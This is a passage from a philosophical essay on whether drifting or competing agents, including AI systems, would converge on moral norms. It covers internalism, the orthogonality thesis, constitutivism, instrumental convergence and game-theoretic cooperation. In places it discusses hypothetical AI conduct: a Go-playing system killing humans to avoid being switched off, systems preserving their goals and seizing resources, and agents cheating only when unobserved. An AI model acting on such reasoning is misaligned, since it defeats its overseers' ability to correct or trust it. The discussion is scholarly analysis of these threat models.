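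A single agent, or an alliance that could enforce an agreement, might avoid the problem by ending competition with outsiders. It would still have to prevent competition among its own parts, such as departments or copies that gain influence by promoting their own growth. If it succeeded, it could make whatever checks it needed without falling behind competitors, and its values would persist whether or not they were correct.

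## Would agents who knew the moral truth act on it?

Agents that know moral truths and ignore them must be possible before selection can favour them. Philosophers call such agents amoralists. An amoralist sincerely judges that an act is right, understands what that means, isn't depressed or weak-willed, and still feels no pull towards doing it. In the colony, an amoralist would be a keeper who agrees with the founders that she owes strangers a tenth of what she produces, but gives them nothing and feels no discomfort about it.

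### Is the amoralist possible?

Internalists about motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have at least some motivation to do it. This motivation may be weak, and greed or exhaustion can defeat it. Mackie attributed to Plato the much stronger view that anyone who knew the good would pursue it despite every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers reject that view.

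Externalists think moral judgements motivate people only when they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral. Most people have such desires, but someone could lack them and still make moral judgements.

The main argument for internalism, which Smith gave in 1994, is that people's motives change when their moral judgements do. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect Jones to stop, unless she was weak-willed. Internalism explains this easily, but Smith argued that externalists can explain it only by attributing to Jones a general desire to do whatever is right. He thought good people care directly about things like justice and their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turned out to be, would be a fetish. But deliberate revision of values seems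 to need something close to this general, or *de dicto*, desire, so anyone who hopes that reflection will improve future values should welcome it.

Externalists reply that people can care both about being moral and about the people they help. Sigrun Svavarsdottir suggests that if someone judges that she should help a neighbour, her desire to be moral may lead her to want to help, and that this second desire may then last without the first.

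The main argument for externalism is that people can easily imagine an amoralist. Internalists answer that the person they imagine only uses moral words in "inverted commas", like a criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" to get a shorter sentence. This reply works less well for a woman who spends 20 years helping the poor because she thinks she ought to, then loses all motivation but still thinks she ought to. She is sincere and still understands what "ought" means. Some internalists now say that her judgement still counts as moral because her earlier judgements moved her, and others look for the motivation in her community. These changes make internalism easier to defend but bring it closer to externalism.

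### Can reason alone move an agent?

Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection moves only someone who wants a cure or thinks she ought to seek one, and Humeans say the same about moral beliefs. Immanuel Kant held that more rational agents both understand morality better and are more motivated to act on it. On his view, a colonist who worked out that strangers matter could act on that belief without any prior sympathy for them.

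Humeans argue that beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. A farmer who believes her barn is full should give up the belief if she finds it empty, but if she wants it to be full, finding it empty gives her a reason to fill it. Anti-Humeans reply that one mental state could be both a belief and a desire if the two concerned different things. For example, it could be a belief that a stranger ought to have food and a desire that he have it.

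Brain research hasn't settled whether a moral belief can motivate action without a prior desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that even if a desire must precede every normal action, many anti-Humeans can agree, because they think a moral belief can produce the desire. The evidence would have to show whether the desire must come before the belief.

This dispute matters for realism because internalism and the Humean view together seem to refute it. If moral judgements necessarily motivate and beliefs alone never do, then moral judgements aren't beliefs and can't be true in the way realists think. Many naturalists, including Railton and Boyd, avoid this conclusion by rejecting internalism. David Brink, another naturalist, adds that if sympathy is a deep and common part of human nature, moral motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary. This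 is somewhat reassuring about humans, but agents that evolved or were designed without sympathy might know the same moral facts and not care about them.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. It might want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

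The thesis implies that such agents are possible, but not that they are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The thesis means that cleverer successors won't necessarily be morally better, but it doesn't imply that they will be worse.

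Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs always motivate a little, an agent might want paperclips far more than it wants to do right. The thesis is therefore compatible with the modest internalism that most internalists now accept.

### Would a superintelligence revise its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to using the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens human survival. The usual argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon think these premises rely on different kinds of intelligence. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals, but the orthogonality thesis is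 plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal an agent has.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful version of AlphaGo, the AI system that plays the board game Go. On the usual argument, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

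The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the system could consider these thoughts and reject them, because intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins stays the same. His *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) also explains why reflection might leave goals unchanged. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal.

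This shows that an agent can reflect without improving its goals. But the argument assumes that the agent will judge goals by its present ones, and a realist who thinks reason can motivate an agent would deny that. Häggström admits his reasoning is somewhat circular here.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

If killing all humans is wrong whatever the AI system wants, Häggström accepts that it might refrain for that reason. He thinks this would require three conditions to hold together:

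1. **Realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
2. **Cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. **Internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds. It covers three of the four conditions that optimism about value drift requires. The fourth is that selection doesn't remove the agents who find the truth. Häggström didn't need to consider this because he was writing about a single powerful system.

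Häggström defines his terms more strongly than is usual. Philosophers normally use "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements can be true or false, and that view doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out which are true. His internalism resembles the view Mackie attributed to Plato. Under ordinary internalism, the system would have some motivation to spare people, but its desire to win at Go might outweigh it.

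An ordinary internalist could also say that a completely unmoved system has never really judged killing to be wrong, so it lacks moral knowledge. An externalist would say that it has the knowledge but lacks the motivation, and on either view the moral truth doesn't restrain it.

An AI system's goal might change over time until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the system could settle on almost any goal, whereas under the Tall Order it could settle only on the goal that true morality prescribes. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, in which there might be a limited number of stable goals and the one a system reached would depend on where it started. Developers would then need to choose a starting goal that led to a good stable one.

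### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths may be the closest thing to real amoralists. They tend to lack empathy and guilt and to behave dishonestly, and many philosophers have asked whether they also fail to understand morality. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. In such dilemmas, people might decide whether to push one man off a bridge to save five others. All three groups judged harm through physical contact less permissible than harm without it, even when both saved more lives. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

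A later review lists the study's sample as 32 men and the correlation between psychopathy and abnormal judgement as 0.02, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.37.

That review, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), combined 23 studies with 27 samples and 4,376 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.14, so psychopathy accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in moral judgement. If half of a group were high in psychopathy and half of the group gave abnormal answers, a correlation of this size would mean that about 57 per cent of the more psychopathic half gave abnormal answers, compared with 43 per cent of the other half. Even this may be an overestimate, because the average was 0.18 in published studies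 and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The results also varied greatly between studies.

The review counts against the popular belief that psychopaths have a severe moral deficit, but it doesn't show that they have moral knowledge. Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers to the dilemmas as abnormal, but if utilitarianism is true, the people who gave those answers were more often right. Many of the samples also consisted of students or members of the public who differed in psychopathic traits, so most participants weren't the cold-blooded offenders that philosophers have in mind.

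Giving normal answers doesn't prove understanding either. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a test in which offenders sorted bad acts into those that are morally wrong and those that only break a convention. The researchers told them that half belonged in each group, and intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in their answers. A clever person might do well by learning which acts other people call "wrong" and using the word in the inverted-commas sense that internalists describe.

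Other studies suggest that psychopathic people understand some parts of morality better than other parts. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but barely affected judgements about physically hurting them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some American online workers what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

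Adina Roskies argues that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, refute internalism because they reason normally about morality but don't seem motivated to act on their judgements. Critics answer that the patients lack genuine moral concepts, or that they do have some motivation. Internalists also regard their view as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it is unclear what observation would refute it.

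### Selection for knowledge without motivation

A simple model shows how selection would act on agents that could understand morality without being moved by it. Suppose an agent lives among others who have moral views and mostly act on them. Understanding these views lets the agent predict who will keep a promise and who will punish a cheat, which adds *b* to its fitness. Being moved by them lowers its fitness by *c*, because the agent makes sacrifices or passes up chances to cheat, but it also earns the agent trust, which adds *t*.

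| Agent | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Doesn't understand others' morality | 1 |
| Understands it but isn't moved by it | 1 + *b* |
| Understands it and is moved by it | 1 + *b* − *c* + *t* |

Understanding spreads if *b* is positive. Agents who understand gain *b* whether or not they are moved, so motivation spreads among them only if *t* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 0.05, *c* is 0.03 and *t* is 0.01, the unmoved agents have a fitness of 1.05 and the moved agents 1.03. Starting from equal numbers, the unmoved would outnumber the moved by nearly seven to one after 100 generations. If *t* were 0.05 instead, the moved would outnumber the unmoved by more than six to one.

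The value of *t* depends on whether others can tell moved agents from unmoved ones. Suppose a partner's trust is worth 0.10. If partners trust 80 per cent of moved agents and 30 per cent of unmoved ones, moved agents gain an extra 0.05 on average, which outweighs the disadvantage of being moved. If partners trust both kinds equally, being moved brings no gain, however valuable trust is.

Perfect imitation would therefore reduce *t* to zero. An agent that understands others' morality well enough to predict them probably also knows how a sincere person would behave, so the skill that increases *b* may also reduce *t*. Trust is also hard to earn when agents meet only once, because partners can't learn from past conduct. Repeated dealings help, but an unmoved agent can protect its reputation by cheating only when no one is watching.

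*t* could be much larger if partners could read an AI system's code and tell what moved it. They might then trust every moved agent and no unmoved ones, which would bring *t* to 0.10. But inspectors reward the motives they want, whether or not those motives are morally right. Häggström gives an example in which a more powerful AI system can read a paperclip maximiser's final goal. It orders the maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, promising to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys and threatening to destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The maximiser changes its goal because that will produce more paperclips. The more powerful system could have used the same method to make the maximiser want monuments instead.

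The benefit *b* doesn't depend on moral truth either, since it comes from knowing what others believe. By the colony's hundredth generation, knowing that strangers matter would help predict the behaviour of only the one colonist in 380 who still gave. Understanding a moral view becomes less useful as fewer agents act on it. Suppose understanding it raises fitness by 0.06 when everyone acts on it, and by proportionately less when fewer do, while maintaining the understanding lowers fitness by 0.01. Once fewer than one agent in six acts on the view, understanding it lowers fitness overall. Selection could then remove the motivation first and the knowledge later, even if externalists are right that the two can exist separately.

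Internalists would say that agents who lose their moral motivation also lose their moral knowledge. On their view, an unmoved agent knows which acts others call wrong, as an anthropologist might know a community's taboos, but doesn't judge those acts to be wrong. So moral knowledge never spread because of *b*, and selection against moral motivation is also selection against moral knowledge. If internalism is true, agents that want to win would even have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that might motivate them.

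This reply protects internalism, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes that drift will lead agents to the truth and keep them there. It also has an odd result if the motivation can come from the believer's community. A keeper who agreed that strangers matter but felt no pull to help them would be making a moral judgement while enough of the colonists still gave, but a keeper with the same thoughts and feelings would not be making one after the givers had died out.

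## Are there norms that any surviving agent must accept?

Constitutivists look for norms that no agent could ignore, because trying to follow them is part of acting at all. By contrast, a person can agree that she owes strangers help and still give them nothing, because nothing else she does depends on that duty. If constitutive norms exist, they apply to every agent, including agents whose values selection has moved very far from ours.

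### What a chess player must want

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, illustrates the idea of a constitutive aim with chess. Checkmate is the constitutive aim of chess because every case of playing chess has this aim, and having it is part of what makes the activity chess. Someone who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to reach checkmate isn't really playing. Players usually have other aims too, such as enjoying themselves or teaching a friend, and they may put off a checkmate to try out a new strategy without giving up the aim.

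Constitutivists need a further principle, which Katsafanas calls Success. If an activity aims at something, the aim sets a standard for that activity and gives reasons to anyone doing it. A chess player who could get closer to checkmate by moving her rook therefore has a reason to move it. If action itself had a constitutive aim, every agent would have certain reasons, whatever else it wanted. This would also avoid Street's dilemma, because constitutivists don't claim that evolution led people to moral facts that exist independently of agents.

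The hard part is finding an aim that is common to brushing one's teeth, robbing a shop and listening to a concert.

### Three accounts of action

Christine Korsgaard gives the most ambitious account in *Self-Constitution* (2009), which Garnett examines step by step in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011). Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. An agent therefore has to take means that work, and she herself has to be the cause, not just some impulse inside her.

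Suppose a colonist wants to go for a walk and also wants to keep working. People can step back from their desires, so she doesn't have to act on whichever is stronger. To make the choice her own, she needs to choose on a principle she identifies with. Korsgaard thinks that a creature that identified only with each impulse as it came would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to act. Because a principle covers every relevantly similar case, the colonist is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, which is to act only on maxims that she could will as universal laws.

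The categorical imperative alone doesn't require an agent to consider anyone else, since someone who keeps what they produce might will that everybody do the same. Korsgaard distinguishes it from the moral law, which tells people to act only on maxims that all rational beings could follow together in a workable cooperative system. To get from the imperative to the moral law, she argues that reasons are public, so that one agent's reasons have force for other agents too. If all these steps succeed, the core of Enlightenment morality follows from the nature of action.

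Garnett isn't convinced by the early steps. He borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, then finds she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on her desire to keep this particular child, not on a general principle. It is hard to see why that would stop her from being an agent. Garnett adds that people can step back from a principle just as they can from a desire, so identifying with principles has no special advantage.

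If following the norms is part of acting, Korsgaard also has to explain how anyone can act badly. She compares an agent to a house, which can have a leaky roof and still be a house. Bad actions would then be defective actions that unify the agent less well. Garnett doubts that her argument leaves room for such degrees, because on that argument an agent seems either to have a principle or to be a heap. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, tries to solve the problem by distinguishing rules that make an activity what it is from rules that regulate it.

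David Velleman makes a weaker claim. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), he describes someone who is sobbing uncontrollably, then recovers some control and decides to have a good cry. She now understands why she is crying, and crying makes sense to her. Velleman thinks behaviour becomes action when a drive towards self-understanding guides it in this way. Katsafanas gives the everyday example of wanting coffee. He would understand himself fetching a cup but would be baffled to find himself pouring the pot down the sink, and this inclines him to fetch the cup. On this view, self-understanding is the standard for every action, and the best action is the one that makes the most sense.

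Velleman gets from this to morality by comparing people to actors who improvise together. What makes sense for each of them depends on what the others do, so they develop shared scenarios, and he thinks the resulting way of life will take the shape of a morality. But in *How We Get Along* he claims only that practical reasoning is "pro-moral", meaning that it favours morality without requiring moral action. Even this support could weaken as values drift. Once hardly anyone in the colony gave, a keeper would make sense to herself and her neighbours, and they would find a giver puzzling.

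On Katsafanas's own theory, action has two constitutive aims, one of which is agential activity. An agent is active when she approves of what she does and would go on approving if she knew everything about the motives behind it. Someone who deliberately snubs an acquaintance is active in a way that someone who avoids him out of unnoticed anxiety is not. If a keeper stopped approving of her contentment with keeping when she learned that it had spread only because keepers left more successors, then her keeping was never fully active. But a giver might lose her approval of giving in the same way, and a keeper who still approved after learning this would pass the test.

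Katsafanas accepts that agential activity alone has very little content, so he adds the aim of meeting and overcoming resistance, which he takes from Nietzsche. He thinks human drives seek a kind of activity as well as a result. For example, he wants to write his chapter in a way that gives him difficulties to overcome. He concludes that agents should reject values that conflict with this aim, and argues that many important norms follow. These norms may not favour kindness, since conquering a neighbour also involves overcoming resistance. His argument also relies on the structure of human motivation, so it may not apply to an AI system that has goals but nothing like human drives.

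All three accounts have to build enough into the idea of action to derive morality from it. Katsafanas illustrates the problem with the example of driving. If "driving" means operating a vehicle while obeying traffic law, every driver has a reason to keep to the speed limit, but only because the definition includes the law. If it means only operating a vehicle, the definition gives drivers no such reason. On the most minimal account of action, to act is simply to bring something about, and this supports at most the instrumental principle, that agents should take the necessary means to their ends.

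Katsafanas thinks that Korsgaard and Velleman both defend a modest account of action and then rely on a richer one. Velleman's evidence supports the claim that agents want some knowledge of what they are doing. To rank actions by how much sense they make, he needs agents to want as much self-knowledge as possible. But a person can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with one popular history.

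### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that constitutivism would fail even if one of these accounts were correct. The aim of chess determines which move is best, but that matters to a player only if she has reason to be playing. If the building is about to collapse, she should stop playing. Enoch thinks the norms of agency have the same limitation. He imagines a sceptic who is content to be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent who lacks the aim that supposedly constitutes agency. To answer this sceptic, constitutivists would have to show that he has a reason to be an agent, and they can't get that reason from the nature of agency.

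Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other pursuit is also an exercise of agency, and so is moving from one pursuit to another. Second, asking whether to be an agent already means weighing reasons, which is what agents do, whereas a chess player can ask whether to play without playing. A shmagent who argues his case is therefore already an agent. A being indifferent to reasons wouldn't argue, and if it happened to make the same sounds, Ferrero says, it would be no more of a problem for constitutivists than a parrot that had learned to recite the objection.

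In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that agency is not inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. Someone may have to act in order to stop being an agent, but that doesn't trap him. Silverstein's office isn't a prison just because he has to do something in it, such as stand up, before he can leave. He thinks the important point is that only agents can have reasons. A sleeper can't wake up for a reason, and squirrels don't act for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reason either has to become an agent. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, as a soldier might when deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade, but he has to answer by the norms of agency. Silverstein admits that his claim about squirrels is controversial.

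In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch argued that "you inescapably do this" is no better a reason for doing something than "you actually do this". Katsafanas answers that constitutivists start from what agents inescapably aim at, not from what they inescapably do. Someone who trips on a crack in the pavement cannot trip well, but an actor who means to trip can succeed or fail. On this reply, any aim gives reasons, and inescapability only explains why some reasons apply to everyone.

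The reply relies heavily on Success, which some philosophers reject. They don't want to conclude that a terrorist who aims at mass casualties has a reason to plant a bomb. They might say instead that rationality requires him either to take the means to his aim or to give it up. Katsafanas thinks constitutivism could still hold after this change, because no agent can give up the aim of action itself and go on acting.

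Ferrero and Silverstein seem right that nobody can step outside agency to demand a reason. But their replies protect only what is essential to acting. As Katsafanas points out, if an aim belongs only to some refined form of agency, agents can escape it by acting in a less refined way. The norms safest from Enoch's objection therefore have the least content.

### From surviving to being bound

Perhaps selection could supply the content that the definition of action doesn't. An evolutionary version of constitutivism might run as follows:

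1. Selection eventually removes every lineage that lacks certain traits.
2. All survivors therefore have those traits.
3. Norms that require those traits therefore bind every survivor.

The first two claims may well be true of some traits, but the third doesn't follow from them. Selection is more like a chess tournament than like the rules of chess. Even if all the finalists studied openings and managed the clock carefully, and the players knocked out in the first round did neither, those players were still playing chess. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, distinguishes a bad move, which is still a move in the game, from moving a rook diagonally, which isn't. Leaving no successors is at most like making a bad move, so an agent that leaves none was still an agent.

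The colony shows the problem with the idea that survival gives a norm authority. Almost everyone there eventually kept everything. If that made keeping everything a norm, the founders' duty to give would have lapsed because the people who fulfilled it had fewer children, and the last person who still gave would be doing wrong.

Enoch's question is also much harder to answer when it is about survival, because an agent can ask whether to survive while remaining an agent. The soldier with the grenade answers no, and although he will have no more children, he acts for a reason.

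A defender might reply that survivors all aim at surviving, so Success gives each of them a reason to survive. But selection requires only traits that result in survival. A parent who feeds her child usually wants the child to be fed, not to leave copies of her genes, and a lineage could last a million years without any member aiming to make it last. Even if every agent aimed to survive, each would have a reason to secure its own survival, not the others'. Two AI systems that needed the same power supply could both follow this norm by fighting over the supply.

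The traits that selection could guarantee are also minimal. Survivors would probably take effective means to their ends, form accurate beliefs about whatever affects them, and keep themselves or their copies in working order. A coherent Caligula could do all of this. Selection also wouldn't make survivors perfect at it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets one in 100 wrong, losing one unit of resources each time. If checking a decision uses 0.02 units, checking them all would use 20 units to save ten, so selection would favour agents that didn't check. Some philosophers would still say that agents ought to check their beliefs, which is another sign that the traits of survivors differ from the norms for agents.

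Some successful replicators may not be agents. Viruses have survived for a very long time without weighing reasons, and a program that copies itself across a network needn't weigh them either. Defenders of the evolutionary argument therefore have to decide which survivors it covers. If it covers them all, it applies norms to things that, on Silverstein's view, can't have reasons. If it covers only agents, their agency explains why the norms bind them, and their survival adds nothing to the explanation.

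Competition might even remove agents. Deliberation takes time and energy, and a simple replicator could do without it. If that gave such replicators even slightly higher fitness, they would eventually displace agents, as the keepers displaced the givers. Constitutive norms would still apply to any remaining agents, but selection would not have helped those agents survive.

### Gaining resources and avoiding destruction

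Agents may also share some tendencies without any selection. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. It complements his orthogonality thesis, since final goals might vary almost without limit while the means to them overlap. An agent that counts grains of sand, one that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases would all fail if they were destroyed too early, and all could do more with extra energy and computing power.

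An agent's reasons to survive and gain power don't depend on copying or competition. They follow from its goal and from facts about the world, so a single AI system with no rivals or ancestors would have them too. Exceptions include a system whose only goal is that someone switch it off by midnight. A system with a small, easily finished task may also have little use for more power.

Cases where an agent fails to conform help show whether instrumental convergence describes norms or only predictions. Suppose an AI system needs electricity to reach its goal, knows this, and lets its batteries run down anyway. If "agents will secure their power supply" was a norm, the system made a mistake, but if it was only a prediction, the mistake was the forecaster's.

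Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, distinguishes wanting an end from willing it. Wanting an end may cause a person to want the means, but that is only a fact about her psychology. She has a reason to take the means once she wills the end, which involves making it her purpose to bring it about. Similarly, an AI system might seek power because its training produced that tendency, and this would fit the prediction without showing that the system was following any norm. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* (2019) finds a related tension in Korsgaard's theory, whose constitutive norms are supposed to both describe agents and guide them.

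Instrumental convergence seems to combine a norm with an empirical claim. The norm is the instrumental principle, that agents ought to take the means to their ends, and the empirical claim is that a few means serve nearly every end. It doesn't follow that agents ought to gather resources regardless of their ends. An agent that wants little makes no mistake by leaving spare resources alone.

Philosophers also disagree about what the norm implies when the end is bad. On the Success principle, a system whose goal is to make paperclips has some reason to seize a power station, although other reasons may outweigh it. Korsgaard thinks that instrumental reasons depend on both the end and the means being permissible, so if seizing the station is wrong, the system has no instrumental reason to do it. On her view, the instrumental principle depends on morality, so it can't be a morally neutral starting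 point for deriving morality.

### Street's alternative

Street accepts that some norms come with having values at all, and thinks they are all formal. Katsafanas treats her theory, Humean constructivism, as a kind of constitutivism about valuing instead of acting. On Street's account, to value something is to take oneself to have a reason, which is more than wanting it. Anyone who values an end also values the means she is fully aware are necessary for it. If a colonist says she values her health, is fully aware that she can't have it without exercise, and sees no reason at all to exercise, she doesn't really value her health. Valuing also involves a range of emotions, and seeing particular features of the world as calling for particular responses.

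Kantians try to derive more from this. They ask the colonist why she values her health, then why she values whatever she mentions in reply, and argue that the questions end only when she recognises the value of humanity. Everyone who values anything would then be committed to valuing other people. Street thinks the questions have no such end. In her view, people justify each of their values by appealing to their other values, and nothing further could justify the whole set. The only standard that applies to everyone is that their values should fit together.

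What an agent has reason to do therefore depends on the values it starts with. A coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, a consequence Street accepts. Among survivors, many of these starting values come from selection. A founder who cared about strangers had reason to give to them, while a descendant who cares only about her relatives may have none, and these claims don't contradict each other.

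Even after selection, the descendant could be wrong about what she owes strangers, and a historian could correct her. Suppose she also believes that people should always repay their debts, and she learns that the colony's first seed came from strangers whom nobody ever repaid. Her own values now give her a reason to send something to their heirs, even if she has never felt any concern for them. But the correction works only because she cares about debts. If selection had removed that value too, the same facts would give her no reason to send anything.

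Two populations that evolved under different conditions could therefore disagree forever about how to treat strangers without either making a mistake. Any agreement between them beyond the formal norms would have to come from similar starting values or similar evolutionary pressures. On Street's theory, replicators that value nothing have no reasons, so if they displaced every creature that values things, the survivors would have no norms to accept.

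## Would competing agents converge on cooperative norms, and are these moral norms?

Agents that must interact share some evolutionary pressures even if they start with different values, because each could gain from cooperating and each is tempted to cheat. Several thinkers therefore look for morality in the terms these agents would settle on. Gauthier takes morality to be what rational agents would agree to. The economist Ken Binmore treats fairness as a way of choosing among stable arrangements, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms studies which norms evolution would produce. None of these approaches requires moral facts that are independent of agents.

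### When cooperation pays

Game theorists usually study this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the other gets 0 (S). Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents who meet once will both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

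The prospect of meeting again can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. An agent who keeps cooperating expects a total of R/(1 − δ). One who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

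If the chance of another round is exactly one half, the agents expect two rounds, and cooperating and defecting each bring 6. If the chance is four in five, they expect five rounds, and cooperating brings 15 while defecting brings 9, so each agent does better by cooperating even if it doesn't care about the other.

The threshold depends on how agents punish defection. Under tit for tat, an agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A cheat can defect, accept one round of punishment and be forgiven, so cooperation is stable only if the chance of meeting again is at least two thirds.

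Cooperation of this kind can also decay by random drift. Conditional cooperators keep defectors out, but they have no advantage over agents that cooperate unconditionally, because the two types behave identically until a defector arrives. If there is a four in five chance of another round after each one, a rare defector gets an average of 9 points from a conditional cooperator and 25 from an unconditional one, while cooperators get 15 from each other. Once more than three in eight agents cooperate unconditionally, defectors do better than both types of cooperator and spread.

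### Too many stable outcomes

Always defecting is stable too, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and repeated games have a great many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the players are likely enough to meet again, any average payoffs that the game makes possible can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In this game, each player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

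Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Ann always cooperates, while Bob defects in three rounds out of every five. Ann averages 1.2 a round and Bob 4.2. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for ever and get 1 a round. With a 95 per cent chance of another round, neither gains by departing.

Agents that meet often may well find an arrangement better for all of them than constant cheating. But one population could share equally while another settled into something like serfdom, and selection within each population would not necessarily change its arrangement. This greatly weakens the claim that competing agents would converge.

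AI agents that can read each other's code would face the same problem. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a result that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. If players choose programs that can inspect each other, the programs can sustain cooperation even in a single meeting. But they can also sustain all the other payoffs that the folk theorem allows in repeated games, so inspection makes cooperation easier without determining its terms.

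### Terms that rational agents would accept

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive the terms of cooperation from rationality. He defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on pursuing one's own interest. Such a constraint might be rational because, in a prisoner's dilemma, agents who each pursue their own interest directly all do worse than if they had cooperated. Gauthier contrasts "straightforward maximisers", who cheat whenever they would benefit, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to do the same, even when they could get away with cheating.

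Constrained maximisers benefit from being trusted, but how much they benefit depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that two of them recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one in 30 per cent of their meetings, and that all other meetings end in mutual defection. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents receive an average payoff of 1.65 and straightforward ones 1.60. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.89 and 1.12, so a small minority of constrained maximisers would die out.

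According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), the part of Gauthier's theory that has met the most scepticism is the claim that rational agents would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices, and he doesn't specify how they could do this. Once a partner has cooperated, an agent who cares only about its own payoff still gets more by cheating. The problem is less serious for agents shaped by selection or by programmers, because they don't have to choose the disposition. But then the theory only explains why constrained agents might be common, and a successful cheat isn't reasoning incorrectly.

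Gauthier also proposes a rule for dividing the gains. Each agent first claims the most it could get from cooperating. The agents then choose the division that makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. If two agents can produce 100 units together and nothing apart, each claims 100, concedes half and gets 50.

The result depends heavily on what the agents have before they bargain. If Ann could seize 80 of the units by force, only the other 20 would be left to bargain over, and the rule would give her 90 and Bob 10. Gauthier excludes this by requiring that nobody enter the bargain with what they gained by making others worse off, unless they did so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. This makes the agreement much fairer, but a strong agent can ask why it should accept the requirement. Gauthier answers that people have no good reason to keep agreements based on coercion,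 so such agreements won't last. That is true only if the victims have something valuable to withhold. Otherwise, he seems to have assumed a moral requirement instead of deriving it.

### Fairness as a way to choose

Binmore starts from the folk theorem and describes a society's social contract as one of the many equilibria of the game its members play. No outside power enforces the contract, so it lasts only if nobody gains by breaking it. On his account, fairness norms evolved because groups that could quickly agree on a good equilibrium did better than groups that fought over which to adopt. People find such an equilibrium by asking, roughly, what they would accept if they didn't know which position they would occupy.

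Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a simple example of choosing an equilibrium. No one thinks the left is the true side, but a society that failed to choose would have many accidents. Fairness is more complicated because people disagree about which equilibrium they want, but here too Binmore sees no need for a moral fact that makes one choice correct.

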